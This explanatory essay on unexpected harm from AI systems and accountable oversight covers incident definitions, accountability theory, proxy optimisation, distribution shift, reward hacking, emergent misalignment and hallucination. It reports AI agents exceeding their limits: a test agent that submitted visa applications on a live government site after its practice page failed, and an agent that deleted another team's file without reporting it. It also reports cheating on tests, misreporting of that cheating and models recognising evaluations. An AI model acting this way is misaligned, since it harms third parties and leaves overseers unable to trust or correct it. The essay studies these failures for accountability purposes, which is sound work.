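# Unexpected harm from AI systems and the case for accountable ethical oversight

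## What an unexpected outcome is and what accountability requires

An unexpected outcome of an AI system is a result that the people who built or deployed it neither intended nor planned for. Some are harmless, and a few are welcome. The harmful ones have led researchers, companies and governments to argue that somebody should be required to check AI systems, report their failures and answer for the results, usually through audits, incident reports and a clear assignment of responsibility. Organisations often combine these in an ethics or oversight framework, a set of principles, roles, procedures and checks for supervising AI.

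In 2026 the AI company Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form when the copy failed to load. The model then found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It submitted one in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic discovered the problem in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said its systems were never compromised.

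So little came of it. But somebody could have noticed the application in May, and it is not obvious whose job that was, or whom the company should have told and how fast. It is also unclear who would have been accountable if a visa officer had acted on one of the forms: the engineer who wrote the test, the manager who let a test model reach the open internet, or the company as a whole.

### Three senses of "unexpected"

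People say "nobody expected this" about different kinds of situations. Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the outcome with the knowledge available at the time. An auditor checking for known faults would have passed the system, and blaming an individual makes little sense. The useful response is to spot the problem quickly and tell everyone who runs a similar system, because the same failure will be foreseeable next time.

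In other cases, somebody could have foreseen the outcome but did not look for it. The remedy is to require tests and audits by people who have time to do them and no stake in a quick launch.

In other cases, somebody foresaw the outcome and warned the people in charge, who ignored the warning. Another audit would only produce another warning for them to ignore. These cases call for a person with the authority to stop the work, a way to get warnings past a reluctant manager, and a body that can later ask why nobody acted.

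The visa applications seem most like a failure to look for a foreseeable problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the unintended actions it disclosed that week happened because a model that could not complete its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A test designer could have asked what an agent with web access would do when a page failed to load. But hindsight makes almost anything look foreseeable, so the dates are better evidence. If anyone had spotted the application in May, the 19 in August would have been foreseeable by any standard. If an engineer had spotted it and a manager had dismissed it, the 19 would count as an ignored warning. Classifying a case therefore depends on records of who knew what and when. Hoefer says one use of incident reports is to help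 courts and policymakers tell foreseeable failures from new ones.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, spent more than 18 months working out a vocabulary for such events. In the resulting paper Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

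- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard has the same definition except that the harm is only potential, meaning that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Perset and Aranda class near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards, but a flaw in a system's design or training can also be a hazard before anything has happened. The OECD's explanatory article *Name it to tame it* uses a chemical plant to show that risk depends on the likelihood of an explosion and the number of people living nearby. Extending the example, a corroded tank is a hazard, a leak that the wind carries out to sea is a near miss,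 and a leak that reaches the town is an incident.

Perset and Aranda rank two categories above the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves death or comparably grave harm, and a disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. They allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one. Harm can also arise before anyone deploys the system, for instance when a developer infringes copyright in training it. An incident need not be unexpected, since deliberate misuse also counts, as when a fraudster asks a system for a fake voice and gets what he wanted.

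By this definition the visa applications were probably a hazard at most, since any harm is hard to identify. Three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, use a different criterion in voluntary guidance they published in October 2026 on what they call a "super intelligence control incident" (US federal documents of that autumn use "super intelligence" for AI). As Hoefer describes it, an AI agent causes a control incident when it takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa case fits this description.

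It is useful to call an event an incident if an AI system's behaviour caused harm or crossed a limit people had set for it, and a near miss if it could easily have become an incident but did not. If only harm counted, 20 false submissions to a government would not be incidents until one of them did damage, which seems too late for agents that act on their own. Laws that compel reporting usually define incidents more narrowly.

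### From developer to affected person

Several organisations usually stand between the people who make a model and the person it harms. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review 122 studies of accountability for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and distinguish four groups. Providers supply the trained model and decide when to release it. Integrators connect it to data and tools and build the interface. Deployers put the product to work in an organisation and set the rules for its use. Overseers monitor the arrangement. EU law also uses "provider" for the party that puts a system on the market, while "developer" is a plainer word for whoever builds it. The list should also include the user, who enters a request or reads the output, and the affected person, who may be neither customer nor user and may not know that an AI system was involved.

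Suppose a hospital buys a tool that ranks patients by urgency. The hospital sees what happens on the ward but cannot inspect the model, and the developer, which knows how the tool was trained, never sees the ward. A nurse may notice that a patient looks far sicker than the ranking suggests but have no authority to change the order. The patient knows the least of anyone involved, despite having the most to lose. If something goes wrong, each organisation can truthfully point to another's part in it.

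Chaturvedi and colleagues note that developers update models after release and deployers alter a model's instructions and the documents it draws on, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

In the visa case, responsibility is about as easy to assign as it can be, because there is only one organisation to question. Anthropic built the model, designed the test and ran it, which made it developer, deployer and user at once. The affected party was a government department that had never agreed to take part.

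### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" to mean almost anything good in how an organisation is run. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens compared the concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He was writing about European Union institutions, but his definition applies easily to AI, and Chaturvedi and colleagues build on the same idea.

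Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. The forum is a specific person or body to which the actor owes an explanation, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must report what it did and, where something went wrong, explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

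Scholars disagree about whether that last element is necessary. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens agrees with those who also require the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only providing information. The forum does not have to impose a sanction. Bovens writes "consequences" instead of "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress for people without being able to formally punish anyone, and because forums often judge an actor favourably and may reward it. A later restatement, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, likewise allows for positive consequences.

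A forum can hold someone to account even if another body imposes the consequences. An audit office can expose waste, but parliament usually has to press the minister, who then presses the agency. Similarly, an outside auditor of an AI system can document a fault but will often depend on someone else to make the developer fix it.

Accountability in this sense comes after the fact. Consulting the public before a decision may be worthwhile, but Bovens classes it as participation. He adds that scrutiny afterwards also helps prevent harm. The idea is that people take more care when they know they will have to explain themselves, and much of the case for accountable oversight of AI rests on this claim.

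By this definition, accountability for the visa applications was only partly in place. There was an actor and an account. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described several kinds of episode, called their real-world impact minimal and said it had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The obligation and the forum were less clear. Curi and colleagues write that the administration's approach to AI regulation had until then been voluntary "at least in name". On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, declared that notifying the government and repairing the damage was "not optional" for any AI company. They did not say what would happen to a company that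 failed to do so.

Accountability is different from transparency, liability and blame. Transparency means making information available. That helps a forum do its work, but nobody in particular has to read the information or respond to it, and Chaturvedi and colleagues call transparency on its own "publication without consequence". Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It is one consequence an actor may face, but a company can settle a claim without explaining what happened. Blame is a judgement that somebody did wrong, and a forum may hear the whole account and conclude that nobody did. When an outcome was unforeseeable, blame is inappropriate, but the actor must still give an account because other developers need it to avoid the same failure.

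### What audits, reports and named responsibility are for

An audit is a structured examination of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The organisation's own staff or outsiders may carry it out. Its purpose is to find faults before or during use, so it suits outcomes that somebody could have foreseen. The criteria limit what an audit can find. If nobody has thought to ask what an agent does when a practice page fails to load, an auditor can check every criterion and still miss the problem.

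In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) want policymakers and organisations to learn from harm that occurred elsewhere in the world and prevent a repeat. They propose 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that reports from different countries are comparable. They offer no specific guidance on what a developer or regulator should do next, although reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. Near misses are also worth reporting. Hoefer argues that they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once.

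*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven dimensions on which reporting systems vary, including who submits and receives the reports, whether reporters can stay anonymous, how the authorities enforce the duty to report and what happens afterwards. These choices matter because a frank report of what engineers knew, and when, is useful to anyone trying to prevent the next incident but, as Hoefer points out, just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor.

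Assigning responsibility means giving a named person both the duty to act and the power to do so. Organisations tend to leave the power vague. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the literature invokes human oversight without stating who reviews the system, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. A person who has the duty but cannot halt the system is mainly there to take the blame. In the visa case, a named owner of the test who had to read what the agents had submitted, and who could cut off their internet access, might well have found the May application before August.

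### How anyone could tell whether these remedies work

Nobody can directly observe the harm that an audit or a rule prevented, and few researchers have tried to estimate it. Chaturvedi and colleagues selected 122 studies from 4,512 records and concluded that most accountability mechanisms in this literature are supported by arguments but not measurements. Technical researchers measure how often models produce false or biased output, but Chaturvedi and colleagues found that governance researchers do not measure oversight or redress. The evidence has to come from several sources and is uneven.

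Theory can explain why AI systems do things nobody intended, which indicates what an auditor could hope to find. Philosophical and legal argument can clarify whom it would be fair to hold responsible. Neither can establish how often a remedy works. Experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. A researcher can tell some participants, chosen at random, that they will have to justify their decisions, tell the others nothing, and compare the results, although an hour in a laboratory is very different from a year inside a company with a product to launch.

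Official inquiries can often obtain documents and question witnesses, so they are the best source on who ignored a warning. But they tend to follow conspicuous failures, so it is risky to generalise from them. A company investigating its own systems has logs that outsiders lack, but it also decides what to publish. Incident records cover many more events and can reveal patterns, though a rising count may reflect more failures or just more reporting. Audit studies can follow a fault after its discovery and show whether the developer repaired it. Surveys and studies of company documents cover the most organisations but provide the least information about what happens inside them. They can show that a firm has an ethics board, but rarely whether the board has ever stopped anything.

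## Theory and laboratory tests: why AI systems do things nobody intended

Researchers have described at least six ways in which an AI system can produce a result nobody wanted, even when the engineers were competent and the software had no ordinary bugs. Decent testing before release would expose some of these problems, but any test the developer thought to run would probably miss others.

### Measuring the wrong thing

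Developers can seldom measure exactly what they want. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but no database records need directly, so the developer uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Most proxies track the real goal fairly well on average. But when a system selects the cases with the highest scores, it picks many whose scores are inflated by error, along with many that deserve to rank high.

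A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let V be the true value of a case and E the error in measuring it, so that the proxy is U = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent of each other, average zero, and follow the normal distribution (the bell curve). Then for somebody who sees only the score u,

expected V, given U = u, is u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the part of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases. If the two variances are equal, it is one half, and a case scoring 3 is worth 1.5 on average. A case scoring 10 is worth 5, so the disappointment grows as the search becomes more extreme. But a higher score still means a higher expected value, and choosing by the proxy remains better than choosing at random. That reassuring part depends on the error being independent of everything else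 and having no extreme outliers.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, showed that optimising too far for a proxy can make the true result worse. Chatbot developers commonly train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then tune the chatbot to score well on it. The researchers treated one large reward model's score as the true score, trained smaller reward models on its outputs, and optimised for the smaller models' scores as a proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, levelled off and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the best proxy score, the true score roughly followed d(α − βd), where d measures how far the selection had moved from the original model's behaviour and α and β are constants fitted to the data. That curve peaks at d =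 α/(2β). Beyond the peak, a team that measured only the proxy score would think its product was improving when it was getting worse.

The error can also disadvantage a particular group. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates. The researchers obtained the scores, input data and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

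The tool predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, without using race. Its predictions were accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work, and to the way the health system treats Black patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a White patient. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital identified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

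In the simple model, this is like giving one group an error that averages −1 instead of zero. With equal variances, a member of that group who scores 3 is worth 2 on average, while anyone else with the same score is worth 1.5. Collecting more data reduces random noise, but it would only measure this bias more precisely.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate the share without the bias, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%, a figure no working algorithm reached. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted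 chronic conditions. Both models performed reasonably well on all the outcomes, so a developer looking at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either.

Doctors made the final enrollment decisions for many patients, but they corrected very little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

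A test before release could have caught this bias by comparing the tool's scores with how ill patients were, separately for each race. The diagnoses and laboratory results needed for that test were already in hospital records. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have made the tool look fair. The manufacturer later confirmed the bias in its own national data. Working with the researchers, it reduced the bias by 84% by having the tool predict health as well as cost.

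### Passing the test and diverging in use

Developers normally test a model on data they held back from training, which come from the same source as the rest. A good score is therefore evidence only that the model will do well on similar data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on large general-purpose models, defines distribution shift as a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The inputs can change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The outcomes can become more or less common, as in a flu season. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, as when a new treatment makes a once alarming symptom much less dangerous.

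A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well in testing. The developer gets one of them more or less by accident. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that these models can fail in different ways after the same shift, so one test will not do for all of them.

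Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, early cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days, so a forecaster cannot tell from early case counts which pair is correct. Yet under the model's equations, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second.

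D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point of training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its score on pixelated ones. The team found similar variation among ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease when they tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies that behaved almost identically on images from the familiar cameras differed markedly on images from the new one.

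An audit can go out of date even if the developer makes no deliberate changes, because a model retrained with the same code and data is, for auditing purposes, a new model.

The models of 2020 were small by current standards, but newer experiments support the same conclusion. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines a method that returns a set of possible answers, sized so that it should contain the right one about nine times in ten. The experimenters kept the deployed model's numerical precision and randomness fixed, and varied the settings under which they calibrated the method. When the settings matched, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, averaged over eight models. When they differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and in the worst pairings to 50.8%. These figures come from one of four datasets, and on another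 the average fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%. The drops occurred without any retraining or change to the questions, and an engineer might change these settings just to save money.

Programs that try to detect AI-written text have a similar weakness. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector on nine kinds of text and tested it on a tenth, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. The detector fell well short of its usual performance in all ten tests. Training it on more sources helped, but not enough.

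Before release, developers can and should test a system under the changes they foresee, such as a new camera, a different patient population or a cheaper configuration. But they cannot foresee every change, and with general-purpose models they may not even know what customers will use the product for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that such a model can look robust because the test resembles its training data, and concludes that robustness requires continued monitoring. Much of the testing therefore has to happen where people use the system, which makes it partly the deployer's responsibility.

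### Scoring well without doing the job

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the actions that led to a good score. The scoring program often cannot distinguish a model that did the task as intended from one that found a shortcut, just as a test mark may not show whether a student learned the subject or found the answer key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes reward hacking as the problem of models converging during training on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The term now also covers agents that exploit a loophole in an ordinary task.

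In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that, over the full range of possible behaviours, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all behaviours alike. Designers therefore cannot generally rely on a proxy having no loophole, though the proof does not show that a system will find one.

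*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts a comic case in which an OpenAI reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores learned to mention creatures. OpenAI then used some of their answers to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning creatures excessively.

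The broadest current comparison of agents is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. Each model's main score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that the company repeated each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

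| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with publicly downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be luck, but luck may partly explain the order among the leaders. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

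Two of Google's models differ by more than 50 points, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains each model. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model it checked for cheating on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The institute notes that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive.

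Instructions not to cheat reduce cheating overall but do not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 resulting records audited. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1%. The pass rate therefore made them look much more capable than they were. With the sternest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated successfully, and the instructions increased cheating in four models.

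How much cheating an evaluator finds also depends on the detection method. Kouremetis notes that an earlier NIST review found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from the same benchmark. One figure is a share of successful runs and the other a share of all logs, but that difference can hardly account for the whole gap. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares two detection methods on one set of runs. Of the five cases found, both methods caught two, an automated monitor alone caught two, and a check for suspiciously high scores alone caught one.

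Asking a model what it did is not a reliable way to check its behavior. AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong in less than half of cases.

Testing before release can show that a model is prone to cheat, and the tracker is good evidence that such tests can rank models. Finding the loophole in a particular customer's task is harder, because the people who set the task would have closed the loophole if they had seen it.

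### Narrow training with broad side effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of a specific job. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write a certain kind of code can unexpectedly change how it behaves outside coding too.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On eight questions chosen to display the effect, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those eight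 questions. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

In the control runs, a model fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, and so did a model trained on the same flawed code when the user in each example had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore cannot have caused the misbehavior. One plausible explanation is that training made the model's general character more malicious because that was the easiest way to fit the original examples. A helpful assistant does not slip flaws into a stranger's program, but it may well write flawed code for a class.

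Later experiments support this reading and make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to one model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice instead of code. They gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour.

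Betley and colleagues published an extended version of their work in *Nature* in January 2026, reporting misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases in some newer models. The same year, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave well. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other topics. Without the penalty, training settled on general misalignment, which fitted the examples more efficiently.

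Developers don't deliberately fine-tune products on secretly sabotaged code, but ordinary training may contain milder lessons of the same sort. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a set of 8,993 tasks built to test whether a model that learns to exploit trivial loopholes will also exploit serious ones, and reports that it does. Faisal reports that Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If so, a loophole in a training task can cause harm well beyond that task.

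A test before release can detect the effect with little effort if it includes questions unrelated to the purpose of the fine-tuning. A company that has adapted a model to write code will naturally test it on code, and such a test would have shown only that the Betley model wrote insecure code. Even a broad test can miss the problem. In one variant, Betley and colleagues made the bad behaviour depend on a certain phrase in the request, and without that phrase the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time.

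### Confident guessing

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state false things fluently and without sign of doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, traces this to two sources.

One source of error is the initial training, in which a model learns to continue text. The model can learn spelling and grammar from their patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If the birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has little basis for telling the true date from a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model with only this training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

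That explains why a model does not know the answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute its tendency to answer anyway to the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty whenever p is above zero. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests is therefore tuning it to guess. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

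In theory, a simple remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer and state the penalty in the test's instructions. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

When OpenAI published the paper, it compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put the older model ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

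Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, introduced its AA-Omniscience test in 2025 with 6,000 questions. The firm's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its late October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

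These rates are shares of the questions a model did not get right, not of all its answers. A knowledgeable model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest would give 59 wrong answers, while a less knowledgeable model that gets 400 right and guesses on 11% of the rest would give 66. The rate describes what a model does when it does not know the answer, which matters most to people who ask hard questions and cannot check the reply.

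GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's test but guessed most among these four models, so no single trustworthiness score would describe it well. Guessing is probably the easiest of the six mechanisms to test for before release, because anyone with a list of questions and answers can count the wrong answers and the refusals. A hospital or law firm that buys the product should still repeat the test with its own questions, since a model that declines general-knowledge questions when it is unsure may still guess often about local drug policy.

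### Parts that work and a whole that fails

In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking more than a million dollars each for an ordinary textbook about flies. Both evidently used pricing programs. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at about 1.2706 times its rival's, perhaps because the seller had no copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each rule was sensible by itself, and a tester examining either program alone would have found nothing wrong. But the two multipliers combine to about 1.268, so every round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate a price of $100 takes about 52 rounds to reach $23.7 million, where the more expensive copy peaked.

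The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean the valve had closed. The light worked as designed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each step made sense to the operators, who could not see how the parts were affecting one another.

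Perrow called accidents of this sort "normal" because he argued that two properties make them inevitable in the long run. One is interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The other is tight coupling, where one event follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to step in. A nuclear plant has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is time to deal with problems. Perrow also argued that safety devices are themselves parts, so adding one can create new interactions. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by adding layers of monitoring.

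Andrew Hopkins, in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), objected that few accidents fit the theory and that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling. Perrow himself accepted that most accidents come from the failure of a component. Other researchers studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to be both complex and tightly coupled, and found organisations that had run them for years with very few accidents. So the theory is more useful for deciding which systems to be suspicious of than for predicting how often accidents will happen.

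Teams of AI agents warrant suspicion because the agents pass work to one another quickly, each sees only part of the task, and their messages can be ambiguous in ways no engineer planned. Mert Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), studied records of such teams at work and identified 14 kinds of failure. Some came from poor design, some from weak checking of the finished work, and others from interactions between agents, as when one withheld information that another needed.

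Adding agents can also weaken the checks that a single agent would have made. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems, and this diffusion of responsibility accounted for much of the gap in safety. In *Worse Together* (November 2026), Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. An agent can serve its user exactly as intended and still help exhaust the shared resource.

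Testing each agent separately will not catch these problems. Testing the whole team can, as in the two studies from November 2026, but the number of combinations grows fast. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. A developer also cannot test its agents with those that belong to other companies, just as neither bookseller could have tested its program against a pricing rule it did not know about.

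### From a laboratory rate to harm in use

Suppose an agent takes a harmful shortcut in 4.1% of test runs. To estimate how often this will happen in real work, one also needs to know how many tasks people give the agent, how many of those offer a shortcut, and how often somebody notices in time, none of which the laboratory test measures. If customers give the agent ten million tasks a month and one in a thousand offers a shortcut, it would take 410 shortcuts a month. If one in ten does, it would take 41,000. These estimates differ by a factor of 100, slightly more than the ratio between the worst and best models in Gray Swan's table.

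Researchers also choose test scenarios where something might go wrong, which would make laboratory rates higher than those in everyday use. But evaluators miss cases, and AISI describes its own counts as lower bounds. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. These errors bias the rates in different directions and nobody knows how large they are, so there is no good reason to assume they cancel out.

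Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An automated classifier rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe. The compilers have not verified the reported events. They also don't know how many tasks went well, and people rarely post about those, so the 3.4% is a share of complaints and cannot be used to estimate the risk of any given task.

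Harm is even harder to estimate, because the same act can do no harm or a great deal depending on where it happens. Deleting a file in a simulation harms no one, and a false birthday matters little in a quiz but possibly a lot in a medical record. In the experiments and studies described here, only Obermeyer and colleagues could count the people a system had treated wrongly, because they had a hospital's records. They counted the patients who missed out on extra care but could not say how much sicker those patients became without it.

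## Philosophy and law: who answers for harm that nobody intended

It is fairly easy to say who should answer for harm that was foreseeable but that nobody tested for, as with the hospital tool that used cost as a proxy for illness. It is much harder when everyone involved seems to have acted sensibly. Philosophers disagree about whether anybody is responsible for harm of that kind, but courts still have to decide who bears the loss.

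### The responsibility gap

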